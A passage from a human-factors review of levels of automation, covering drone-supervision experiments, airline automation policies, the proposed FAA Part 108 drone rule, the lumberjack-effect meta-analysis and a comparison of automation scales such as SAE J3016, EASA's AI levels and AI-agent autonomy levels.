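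The Air Force experiments suggest that separate levels for separate tasks can cause similar errors. Participants assigned new targets to drones and then planned the drones' routes, with each task at a low or high level of automation. In the first experiment, people completed both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. In a follow-up with more demanding work, people performed better across several tasks when the levels were similar. Ruff and Calhoun interpret the errors at mixed levels as mode errors.

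One objection to detailed profiles, which give each stage or function its own level, is that the operator has to remember which combination applies at any moment. Ruff and Calhoun warn that fine adjustments during a mission could cancel the benefit of the automation. They also admit that "similar" levels are hard to define across tasks, because a list of options for assigning drones may not help as much as a list of possible routes.

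Announcing each change helps only if the operator notices and understands the announcement. In Miller's experiment, participants saw a line of text when the level changed and a panel showing the new level, but were given no reason for the change. Miller also cites a study by Cummings in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles were less aware of the mode when questions appeared in a chat window. A distracted operator could easily miss an announcement that disappears after a few seconds, so the current level should stay visible beside the task it affects.

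### Handing control back

When the computer returns a task, the operator must understand the situation before acting. If this takes 20 seconds, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 550 metres in that time. The controls may also be in the wrong position. If the drone is turning away from another aircraft while the operator's stick is centred, an immediate handover would stop the turn.

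It is safer for the computer to announce the handover, keep flying until the operator acknowledges it, and then release control. The computer also needs a plan for when nobody answers, such as circling in a clear area. This sequence is especially important with performance triggers, because they return work to operators who have recently done well, and two fast clicks on warning lights are weak evidence that someone is ready to fly.

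Displays can shorten the time an operator needs. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment on switching between the cameras of two drones. One display zoomed out to a wide synthetic view and then zoomed in on the new location, instead of cutting straight to the second camera. This took several seconds but helped people decide where to point the camera. Results were better with a version in which the operator controlled the wide view and started the zoom, although the researchers thought a longer automatic pause might work as well.

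Another approach returns work to operators before anything goes wrong, so that they stay in practice. In a 1996 experiment that Miller describes, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants take over an engine-monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a half-hour session. They found that adaptive automation could help people detect automation failures. Such handovers make sense only in quiet periods, because they give the operator extra work.

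### What airlines learned from policies on levels

Airline pilots have changed levels in flight for decades. They can fly by hand, dial in a heading and altitude for the autopilot to hold, or have the autopilot follow the route stored in the flight management system. Around 1990, airlines began writing policies on this choice. Delta Air Lines told its pilots to use the level that best served safety, comfort and the company's other priorities, and to stay proficient at every level. In a 1997 lecture that became well known among pilots, Warren Vanderburgh of American Airlines urged them to drop to a lower level when managing the automation took too much of their attention.

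*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a joint working group of industry and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined how such policies had worked. Several airlines that had defined rigid levels later decided that the definitions implied a ranking that did not exist. Pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in different combinations. A pilot may steer by hand while the automatic throttle holds the speed, or leave the steering to the autopilot and set the thrust by hand. Neither combination is clearly a higher level.

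Those airlines kept fixed definitions only for fully manual and fully automatic flight. Between the two, they let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. The working group also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and that mode confusion persisted. It recommended that airlines write policies about managing the flight path, with automation as one means of doing so.

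The FAA took the same approach in its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), which treats manual flying, automated systems and monitoring as parts of one job. The airlines' experience is strong evidence about the usability of the levels, because they had trained pilots in them and used them on ordinary flights before giving them up. It can't show that crews made fewer errors after the change, because none of it is a controlled comparison.

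### The US rule for drones beyond visual line of sight

The leak drone flies far beyond its operator's view, which the FAA's Part 107 rules for commercial drones normally forbid. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most such flights need an individual waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. According to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*, Part 108 would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation that operates the drones.

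The proposal assumes highly automated aircraft. A "flight coordinator" would oversee them and could intervene through simplified commands, but not by flying with a stick. This is closer to changing a route than to manual control, so the coordinator could not fall back on the lowest level of automation as an airline pilot can. The coordinator's control would depend largely on which commands the manufacturer provided and how quickly the aircraft responded to them.

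DroneXL (2026) reports that the most disputed provision is the one on which aircraft must yield when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude. This rule affects the level of automation that collision avoidance needs. A drone that must always yield may not have time to wait for its coordinator's approval. If it had right of way, it could keep to its route more often.

The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the Part 108 rule. The agency sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July without making the text public, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by law, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the FAA publishes the rule, operators can't be sure that the coordinator's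 powers will match the proposal.

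## What the chosen level does to operators and missions

Researchers test whether the level of automation makes a difference by giving people the same task at several fixed levels and comparing the results. In some experiments, every participant works at every level. In others, separate groups work at one level each, which requires more people but prevents practice at one level from affecting results at the next.

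A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, written p < 0.05. If a difference isn't significant, there may be no real effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

### One operator, four drones, four levels

In *Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan describe an experiment in which one person supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to get them to 19 targets on time, steer them around threats and answer a commander's questions in a chat window. At each target, the operator had 10 seconds to arm the weapon and then 20 seconds to fire it. Each session lasted 30 minutes.

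Nine of the 12 participants were US Air Force officers or officer trainees, and nine had some flying experience. Each participant used only one level, with three people assigned to each. Everyone completed two sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. For example, a new target could appear or a drone could have to return to base.

| Name | Level on the ten-level list | What the computer did |
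|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed deadlines and arrival times in a table |
| Passive | 2 | Displayed the same information as coloured timelines for the next 15 minutes |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods and recommended postponing particular targets |
| Super active | 6 | Displayed the timelines, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

These designs match the ten-level list only loosely. The passive level changed the display but offered no options. The super active level automated firing but left out the active level's warnings and recommendations, which had helped with scheduling. The experiment compared four combinations of features, so a difference in results between two of them may not come from their position on the list.

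Mitchell and colleagues gave each session a score from 0 to 1,000, based mainly on the targets destroyed, with deductions for errors. They also measured how long drones waited for the operator to take a required action. The table gives the p-value for the overall effect of level on each measure, followed by the levels that differed in pairwise comparisons.

| Measure | Effect of level | Which levels differed |
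|---|---|---|
| Score | p = 0.076 | Super active beat active, but only with frequent replanning |
| Total waiting time | p = 0.018 | Super active was shorter than manual |
| Waiting while the operator worked on that drone | p = 0.003 | Active and super active were shorter than manual and passive |
| Time to answer chat questions | p = 0.002 | Manual was slower than passive and active |
| Self-rated workload | p = 0.779 | None |
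| Strikes on targets the operator should have spared | p = 0.878 | None |

Super active (management by exception) scored best on several measures. But the levels divide into two clear groups only in the third row, with no significant difference within either group. On the overall score, the researchers could distinguish only one pair of levels, and only in the busier session.

Most waiting happened because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them (63% of waiting time with 7 changes of plan and 72% with 13). This kind of waiting had a very strong negative correlation with the score (−0.89), partly because a missed target both added 30 seconds to the waiting time and lowered the score.

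Some operators became overloaded in the busier session. One left a drone circling for over seven minutes, so it missed three targets, but kept two of the others on plan. Another tried to manage all four, missed deadlines with several, and improved only after giving up on one drone's targets. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that more autonomy cannot remove the limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, because the person still has to notice what is happening. This is plausible, but their participants had at most two hours of training, and the researchers expected more practice to reduce the time drones spend waiting for the operator's attention.

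### The wrongful strikes and the failure of the active level

The results of Mitchell and colleagues hardly support a warning about management by exception in particular, although their summary says that drones destroyed friendly targets in more cases at that level. Across the 24 sessions, there were eight strikes on targets that the operator had been told to spare, seven of them in the busier sessions. The manual level had the most strikes. There were nominally about 60 opportunities for this error, and eight errors among 12 people are too few to rank four levels by danger.

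The errors may still have had different causes. The researchers suspect that manual operators were too busy, or too absorbed in a fixed routine of checking screens, to act on a late order. They think super active operators had become complacent about firing. Those operators did stop the computer correctly 13 times, but they used the veto button only five times. In the other cases they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps and suggests that they understood the plan.

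The active level did worst, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had favoured this kind of cooperation between person and computer. Its software identified times when several drones would need attention at once, highlighted them on the timelines, and recommended postponing a target. The operator then had to request the delay, which could be refused.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the highlighting. Operators who could see problems many minutes ahead tried to perfect all four schedules, when they would have done better to deal with the next few minutes. They often kept requesting delays up to the last moment, when they were unlikely to get one. They also watched the timelines so closely that they neglected the map, and some drones flew straight through threats. Manual operators requested delays only for deadlines they were about to miss, and performed about as well as passive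 ones.

A successful request to postpone a target could also leave the operator short of time at the next one. In the original plan, each drone reached each target 30 seconds before the arming window opened. If an operator postpones one target by 45 seconds, the drone reaches its next target 45 seconds late, which is 5 seconds into the 20-second firing window. Arming and firing take about 5 seconds each, so the operator has only about 5 seconds to spare.

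This explanation fits what the researchers saw, although the statistical evidence that active operators requested more delays was weak (p = 0.065). It also applies more to this particular display than to level 4 in general, because the software could highlight any number of busy periods, however distant, and did not show how uncertain its predictions were. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that the result may be specific to this design. They thought the passive level probably offered the best value, because it had no serious weakness on any measure.

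### Consent against exception

Mitchell and colleagues left out levels 3 and 5 because they considered them too similar to levels 4 and 6. Their experiment therefore can't show whether management by exception is better than management by consent.

*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) summarises two drone experiments by Ruff and colleagues that compared consent with exception directly. In the first, from 2002, consent gave better mission efficiency and situation awareness. In the second, from 2004, exception led to higher workload and poorer performance.

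Reynolds then ran his own comparison with 24 students, a third of them training as pilots and a third as air traffic controllers. In each mission, they checked 15 images to see whether software had marked the right vehicles as threats. The software was right 80% of the time. Under consent, each image stayed pending until the student made a decision. Under exception, the software's answer took effect after 15 seconds unless the student responded first. Every student used both arrangements while also dealing with intruding aircraft and a status light.

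| Measure | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on images | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per image | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Time to respond to the status light | 8.4 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Time to respond to an intruding aircraft | 7.5 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

None of these differences was significant, nor were those in workload or situation awareness. This may be because students under exception dealt with an image in less than 4 seconds on average, so the 15-second countdown can rarely have run out and they were doing almost the same work at both levels. The result shows that a timed veto makes little difference to people who have plenty of time, but not what happens when they are too busy to answer.

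In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) compared four levels of automation by having 41 participants use all four. Four simulated drones searched for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The drones photographed possible targets, and each target had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral.

At the manual level, the participant chose the label. With advice, the computer suggested a label, but the participant selected one from a menu. With consent, the computer filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. With veto, the computer filled in and confirmed the label, and the participant could change it afterwards. This "veto" is level 7 on the ten-level list, because the computer acts without first giving the participant time to object.

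| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified targets | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |

Manual and advice did not differ significantly on any of these three measures, and neither did consent and veto. But both lower levels differed significantly from both higher ones on all three. The four levels therefore formed two groups, separated by a tiny change in procedure. The computer gave the same information with advice as with consent, but with consent it also filled in the menu, which participants said saved them time and attention.

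The improvement in accuracy was modest. Each mission had 26 targets, of which the drones missed two and mislabelled two. If the accuracy figure counts all 26, a participant who did nothing at the veto level would have scored 22 out of 26, or 84.6%. The average score was 88.5%, so people added about one correct target to the 22 the computer could get alone.

Participants failed to correct the computer's wrong labels most often at the veto level. They also had to choose a safe route for the convoy at the end of each mission. Four of the 41 chose wrongly at the manual level, none with advice, one with consent and two with veto. Rebensky and colleagues take these results as signs of complacency at the veto level and recommend consent for identifying targets. That is a reasonable precaution, but they reported no significance tests for either result, and a difference of one or two people could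 easily be due to chance.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) did find a difference between two automated levels. At both levels the computer located and identified a target, but the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon only with partial automation. Pilots' accuracy on a tracking task differed significantly between the two levels, and they responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation. This supports leaving the final decision to the pilot for performance reasons, in addition to any moral or legal ones.

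### Taking over after a failure

The software in the drone experiments sometimes gave poor answers but never stopped working. To study the out-of-the-loop problem, researchers have to take the automation away and see how well people manage without it.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, to help them make decisions. The level of automation ranged from advice to full automation. After the program failed, participants who had worked with more automation took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. Intermediate levels reduced both problems. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was passivity, because a person who reads an answer learns less about the situation than one who works it out.

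Endsley and Kaber tested their allocation table in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and the test included several automation failures. The effects depended on which function they automated.

- **Implementing.** People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had played no part in implementing.
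- **Generating options.** Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did it alone.
- **Selecting.** When the computer chose the option, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, but performance improved only slightly.

The result for selecting is consistent with the driving experiments in which automation improved situation awareness.

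The result for generating options also means that performance need not rise or fall steadily along the scale. In the allocation table, batch processing (level 3), decision support (level 5) and a rigid system (level 7) differ only in who generates the options. The person generates them at level 3, both do at level 5, and the computer does at level 7. If the finding holds for these three levels, performance falls from level 3 to level 5 and recovers at level 7, which a designer would not predict from level 5's middle position alone.

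### The lumberjack effect

Results vary so much between experiments that researchers have tried to combine them. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated. No experiment compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one, so the ranking did not depend on how the stages were weighted.

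For each measure, they calculated a coefficient that shows whether the measure rises or falls with the ranking. The coefficient is +1 if every step up the ranking raises the measure, −1 if every step up lowers it, and close to 0 if the measure does not consistently rise or fall.

| Measure | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
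| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | −0.24 (not significant) |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and worsen recovery. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

The coefficients describe direction but not size. A takeover delay of two seconds and one of two minutes can produce the same coefficient. They can also conceal ties between levels. Endsley and Kiris's experiment has a coefficient of −0.84 for situation awareness. Five levels form ten pairs, and if three pairs are tied and the other seven all point downwards, the standard formula gives

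−7 / √(10 × 7) = −0.84.

A strong overall trend is thus compatible with three levels that the experiment could not distinguish.

Onnasch and colleagues also found that the harm was most likely when automation crossed the boundary from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. A computer that calculates the chance of a pipeline leak leaves the operator to decide what to do, but if it also recommends a repair crew, the operator can agree without thinking through the alternatives. If this boundary is real, an increase in automation that crosses it matters more than one that does not.

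### The challenge from the control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the lumberjack effect applied to complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested it with experienced operators carrying out realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The predicted trade-offs did not appear.

Jamieson and Skraaning also make a more general objection in their response to Kaber, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind. In their view, a complex system's behaviour emerges from interactions between its parts and is essentially unpredictable, so experiments on simpler tasks can't show how a control room will perform. They would prefer to study complex work directly and derive design principles from what they observe.

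Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measurements and the results limited what the control-room study could show. "DOA" means degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is a proposed trade-off in which automation that helps in routine work causes harm when it fails. If extra automation made no difference in the study, there was no benefit for a failure to reverse, so the study could not properly test the trade-off.

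This is a good defence of the lumberjack effect as a theory, but if realistic automation often has no measurable effect on experienced operators, a rule about what happens when it does have one is of limited use to a control-room designer. But failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, especially as experienced operators are scarce and such studies tend to be small.

The two sides also need to agree on what counts as a failure. In the meta-analysis, recovery meant that the operator did the task by hand after the automation broke down completely. Failures in complex systems are often less clear. The crew of Asiana flight 214, for example, did not know that the automatic throttle had stopped controlling their speed.

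For now, designers can reasonably assume the trade-off applies to tasks that resemble the laboratory ones, such as one operator checking a computer's choices. If a crew will be running a power plant, designers should test the particular system with the people who will use it, including during partial failures.

### Gradual steps or broad bands

Research on driving also suggests that some changes of level matter much more than others. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, concluded that the two systems differ markedly because of what the driver has to do. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic, but the driver still has to watch the road, whereas highly automated driving lets the driver attend to something else. When drivers did other tasks, their situation awareness was worse with either system than in manual driving.

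It is harder to tell how partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise, compares with other levels. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some found the same workload as in manual driving, while others found that partial automation made workload less suitable for the task. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Comparing partial automation with manual driving can show whether it has an effect, but not whether that effect differs from those of the levels immediately above and below it.

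Researchers could also mistake a gradual slope for broad bands. Suppose each participant tries every level, and let d be the average difference between two levels divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs roughly

n = (2.8 / d)²

participants. Now suppose that the whole change from manual to full automation gives d = 1, and that the effect is spread evenly over the steps between them. For simplicity, let the standard deviation be the same for every pair of levels.

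| Levels in the scale | Difference between neighbours (d) | Participants needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | About 8 |
| 4 | 0.33 | About 71 |
| 10 | 0.11 | About 635 |

An experiment with 40 people would easily distinguish the two ends of the ten-level scale but would usually show no difference between neighbouring levels, even though every step had an effect. By the same formula, Reynolds's 24 participants allowed him to reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 or more, so his result is inconclusive. Mitchell and colleagues had three people in each separate group, so they could reliably detect only differences of more than two standard deviations between people.

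The drone-team experiment gives better evidence for bands because accuracy improved mainly at one step. It rose by 0.7 percentage points from manual to advice and 4.1 from advice to consent, then fell by 0.6 from consent to veto. A steady slope would have added about 1.4 points at each step to reach the same total gain of 4.3. Distress and workload also changed most between advice and consent.

But the studies found breaks at different places. Rebensky and colleagues found one between levels 4 and 5, where the computer began to fill in the answer. Mitchell and colleagues found one between levels 2 and 4, but only for one kind of waiting. The meta-analysis puts the important boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. Ruff and colleagues found a difference between consent and exception, but Reynolds did not.

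These results are easier to reconcile if a change of level matters only when it changes the operator's work. A menu that was already filled in saved participants a decision and several movements for each target. A 15-second veto period changed almost nothing for students who answered in 4 seconds, although it would change a lot for someone who looked at the screen once a minute. Before comparing two levels, researchers could therefore record how often the computer acts without an answer. If it rarely does, the two levels give operators nearly the same task.

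## Why scales have different numbers of levels

If a change of level matters only when it changes the operator's work, a scale needs only one level for each kind of work. Researchers have never agreed on how many kinds there are. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* (Vagia, Transeth and Fjerdingen, 2016) compares scales going back to the late 1950s so that readers can choose one that suits their needs. More scales have appeared since, particularly for AI.

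The ten scales below come from several fields. Riley's is part of a general model of people and machines working together, and Clough wrote his at the US Air Force Research Laboratory to compare drones. The usual reference for cars is J3016, a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers, titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has its own levels for AI in aviation, which it summarised for other regulators (EASA, 2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a scale for programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as searching the web or running code.

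| Scale | Year | Purpose | Levels | What the levels count | Bottom | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1978 | Describing control of undersea robots | 10 | Who decides, acts and reports | No computer help | Computer ignores the operator |
| Riley | 1989 | Modelling human-machine systems | 12 | How independent the machine is | None | Autonomous |
| Endsley and Kiris | 1995 | Experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem | 5 | Who makes a decision | Manual | Full automation |
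| Endsley and Kaber | 1999 | Experiment on a control task | 10 | Who performs each of four functions | Manual control | Full automation |
| PACT | 2002 | Fighter cockpits | 6 | The pilot's authority over a task | Commanded | Automatic |
| Sheridan's shorter list | 2002 | Textbook | 8 | Who decides, acts and reports | No computer help | Computer ignores the operator |
| Clough | 2002 | Comparing military drones | 11 | What the drone can do | Remotely piloted | Fully autonomous |
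| SAE J3016 | 2014, revised 2021 | Cars | 6 | Driving roles and operating conditions | No driving automation | Full driving automation |
| European aviation levels | 2023 | Guidance on AI in aviation | 4 | The person's part in the operation | Automated information only | Advanced automation |
| AI agent levels | 2025 | Designing AI agents | 5 | The user's role | Operator | Observer |

Seven of these scales have between five and ten levels. Riley's and Clough's have more, and the European one has fewer. Other short scales include the four levels for smart homes that Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) used to design a simulator in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*. Zenseact, which makes car software, has only two categories, supervised and unsupervised, according to *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén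 and colleagues, 2023). At the other extreme, Riley combined his 12 levels with seven levels of machine intelligence, which gives 84 possible states.

### How questions add up to levels

Most scales of authority change one thing at a time. The ten-level list, for example, changes the computer's offers first, then who carries out the action, then the permission needed and finally the reports. The length of such a list depends on how many questions its authors included and how many answers they distinguished. If the first question has k₁ possible answers, the second has k₂, and so on, a ladder that changes one answer at a time has

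N = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) + …

levels. The table applies this to five scales and gives the number of answers to each question. A dash means that the scale leaves the question out.

| Scale | Help with options | Who carries out the action | Permission | Reports | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level list | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| Sheridan's shorter list | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
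| PACT | 3 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Cummings and colleagues' version | 4 | – | 3 | – | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 |
| Endsley and Kiris | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 |

Sheridan's shorter list, in *Humans and Automation* (2002), has eight levels because he merged the level where the computer offers a complete set of options with the one where it offers a few, and dropped the level where it reports only when it decides to. Endsley and Kiris used five levels: manual work, advice, consent, veto and full automation.

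The formula does not come from a published source. It describes these scales after the fact, and someone free to choose the questions could fit it to almost any number of levels. But it helps explain how two six-level scales can differ. PACT separates advice the pilot requests from advice the computer gives unprompted. Cummings and colleagues' version has four kinds of offer and doesn't distinguish who carries out the action.

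Endsley and Kaber's scale has ten levels. It covers four functions with three possible allocations each, which would give nine levels if every step moved a single function one allocation closer to full machine control. But some of the steps change two functions at once or return work to the human.

### Merging neighbouring levels

Authors can also shorten an existing scale by merging adjacent levels. Reducing ten levels to six means keeping five of the nine boundaries between them, and there are 126 ways to choose those five. A designer who knows only that a scale has six levels therefore knows very little about what they are.

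Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, reproduce a version by O'Neill and colleagues that sorts the ten levels into three groups. Levels 1 to 4 become "no autonomy", 5 and 6 become "partial", and 7 to 10 become "high". This version separates levels 4 and 5, which Cummings and colleagues joined in theirs.

The two levels can reasonably be merged or kept separate. An operator may press a single key at either level, but only at level 5 does the computer always carry out the action. The drone-team experiment by Rebensky and colleagues favours keeping them separate, because performance improved mainly when the computer began to fill in the answer, a difference that designers could not describe with the merged version.

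Sheridan, Cummings and O'Neill all kept the boundary between levels 6 and 7, where the operator loses the chance to stop an action before it starts. This is some evidence that the boundary matters, although all three started from the same list.

### Authority, ability and operating conditions

Scales that measure different things need not have the same number of levels. Clough's scale ranks drones by their abilities. At level 0, a person flies the drone remotely. At level 1 it follows a mission loaded in advance, at level 2 it can accept a new one, and at levels 3 and 4 it copes with faults and unexpected events. From level 5 upwards, drones coordinate with each other and respond to more and more of the battle around them. These abilities don't determine what the drones may do without permission. A swarm could be near the top of Clough's scale and still need its operator's approval for every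 action, which would put it at level 5 on the ten-level list.

Engineers can add a level to a scale of ability whenever they build a machine that can do something new. A scale of permission has fewer useful levels, because a machine must wait for approval, allow time for an objection, or act without doing either. This may be why the longest scales in the first table cover more than authority.

Gao and colleagues also have a six-level scale of ability, from a machine with no AI at level 0 to one with a personality and collaborative behaviour at level 5. Level 3 specifies a large language model with memory, so this scale may become outdated sooner than one based on permissions. They insist that even a level 5 system should leave critical decisions to people.

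J3016 combines driving roles with operating conditions.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Dealing with failures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
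| 5 | System | System | System | Any road a competent driver could manage |

The formula fits here too. The steering and speed column has three possible answers and the other three columns have two each, so the number of levels is 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The last step, from level 4 to level 5, doesn't change the human's role. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) reduces the six levels to four roles: driver (level 0), assisted driver (levels 1 and 2), backup driver (level 3) and passenger (levels 4 and 5). The passenger has nothing to do at either level, but a level 4 car works only in the conditions its designers chose. Those conditions can be narrow or broad, so a shuttle confined to one university campus and a taxi that covers a dozen cities are both at level 4.

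The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy for ships, based partly on whether seafarers are on board. The second and third degrees both describe a ship under remote control, but only the second has a crew on board.

Another approach is to give each variable its own scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy, the extent to which designers let an agent work without its user, from agency, its capacity to carry out intentions. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives each variable five levels, which allows 25 combinations. It treats whether an action can be undone as part of agency, because a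 person's approval does not make a deleted file easier to recover.

### Designers, operators and regulators

The intended user of a scale also affects its number of levels. Feng and colleagues wrote for developers, and they show how one agent, with the same model and tools, could work at any of their five levels. In their example, a user asks the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

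| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles such as a missing password, or for actions that need approval. |
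| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its log or switch it off. |

For a developer, each level is a different product with its own interface. A level 2 agent needs a shared document that the user and the agent can both edit, while a level 4 agent needs a list of actions that require approval and some way to keep the user from approving requests without reading them.

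Military pilots need levels that match how they think about a flight. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a framework for US Air Force drones, has five levels for each of three groups of functions. Core functions fly and navigate the aircraft, mission functions operate its sensors and weapons, and teaming functions coordinate it with other aircraft. Pilots use the levels to specify what they expect from a drone, and engineers then work out the software, hardware and data that each function needs. This grouping gives engineers 15 separate descriptions to build from while pilots learn no more than five levels for any group.

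Regulators need to know which rules apply. EASA's levels are broad for this reason:

- **Level 0.** AI collects and analyses information without dealing directly with the user or influencing a decision.
- **Level 1.** AI helps people obtain information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2.** AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3.** AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

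EASA published guidance for these levels in stages. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2 and subdivides both. At level 2, for example, it separates systems that cooperate on the user's own goal from those that collaborate on a shared goal. Applicants therefore get finer distinctions than the four levels suggest. EASA issued its first rulemaking proposal in November 2025, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports plans for a second in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3, which extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. EASA accepted comments until 12 August and still described the text as a proposal in September.

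J3016 began as a vocabulary. It imposes no requirements, as Fernández Llorca notes, but governments have increasingly used it in law. The latest revision dates from April 2021. The international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the same six levels. Work on a revision of that version began in August 2023, and in September 2026 BSI, the British standards body, listed it as current but under review.

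J3016's prominence has encouraged others to imitate it. According to *Towards a Standard Taxonomy for Levels of Automation in Heavy-Duty Mobile Machinery*, manufacturers of machines such as excavators have no common scale, so each adapts the SAE levels in its own way. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses levels 0 to 5 for AI teammates. Its level 3 agent may ask a human to take over, and its level 5 agent works in all conditions, much like cars at those SAE levels. Some scales may therefore have six levels partly because readers already know the SAE levels, rather than because the new field needs six.

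### Whether manual control counts

The number of levels in a scale can depend on whether the level without automation is counted. Warg and colleagues refer to SAE's "five levels of automation" but list six, because level 0 has no automation. If we leave manual work out of the other scales too, PACT falls from six levels to five, Clough's scale from eleven to ten, and the ten-level list to nine. The scale for AI agents stays at five because even its first level includes help from the agent. PACT, SAE's J3016 and the agent scale then all have five levels, although their published totals differ.

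Level 0 has no fixed meaning either. A level 0 car has no driving automation, while a level 0 aviation system already uses AI to process information. The smart-home scale uses letters instead, but they run from A for automatic to D for manual, so a reader who expects later letters to mean more automation will get it backwards.

The top levels vary just as much. A level 10 computer on Sheridan's list ignores its operator. At PACT's top level, the pilot can still interrupt, and a level 5 AI agent has an off-switch. A level 5 car goes where its passenger tells it, because J3016 leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task. Fernández Llorca uses this exclusion to answer a joke that a truly autonomous car might take its owner to the beach instead of work.

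### Translating one scale into another

A conversion table between the scales soon fails because they count different things. When a car has to brake for a slower one, for example, the table would compare the car's SAE level with the ten-level rating of that single decision.

| Car | SAE level | Rating of the braking decision |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 0 | 1 |
| Driver brakes while the system steers | 1 | 1 |
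| Adaptive cruise control brakes | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| System steers and brakes, driver watches | 2 | 6 or 7 |
| System drives, driver is the backup | 3 | 6 or 7 |
| System drives, no backup needed | 4 or 5 | 7 or higher |

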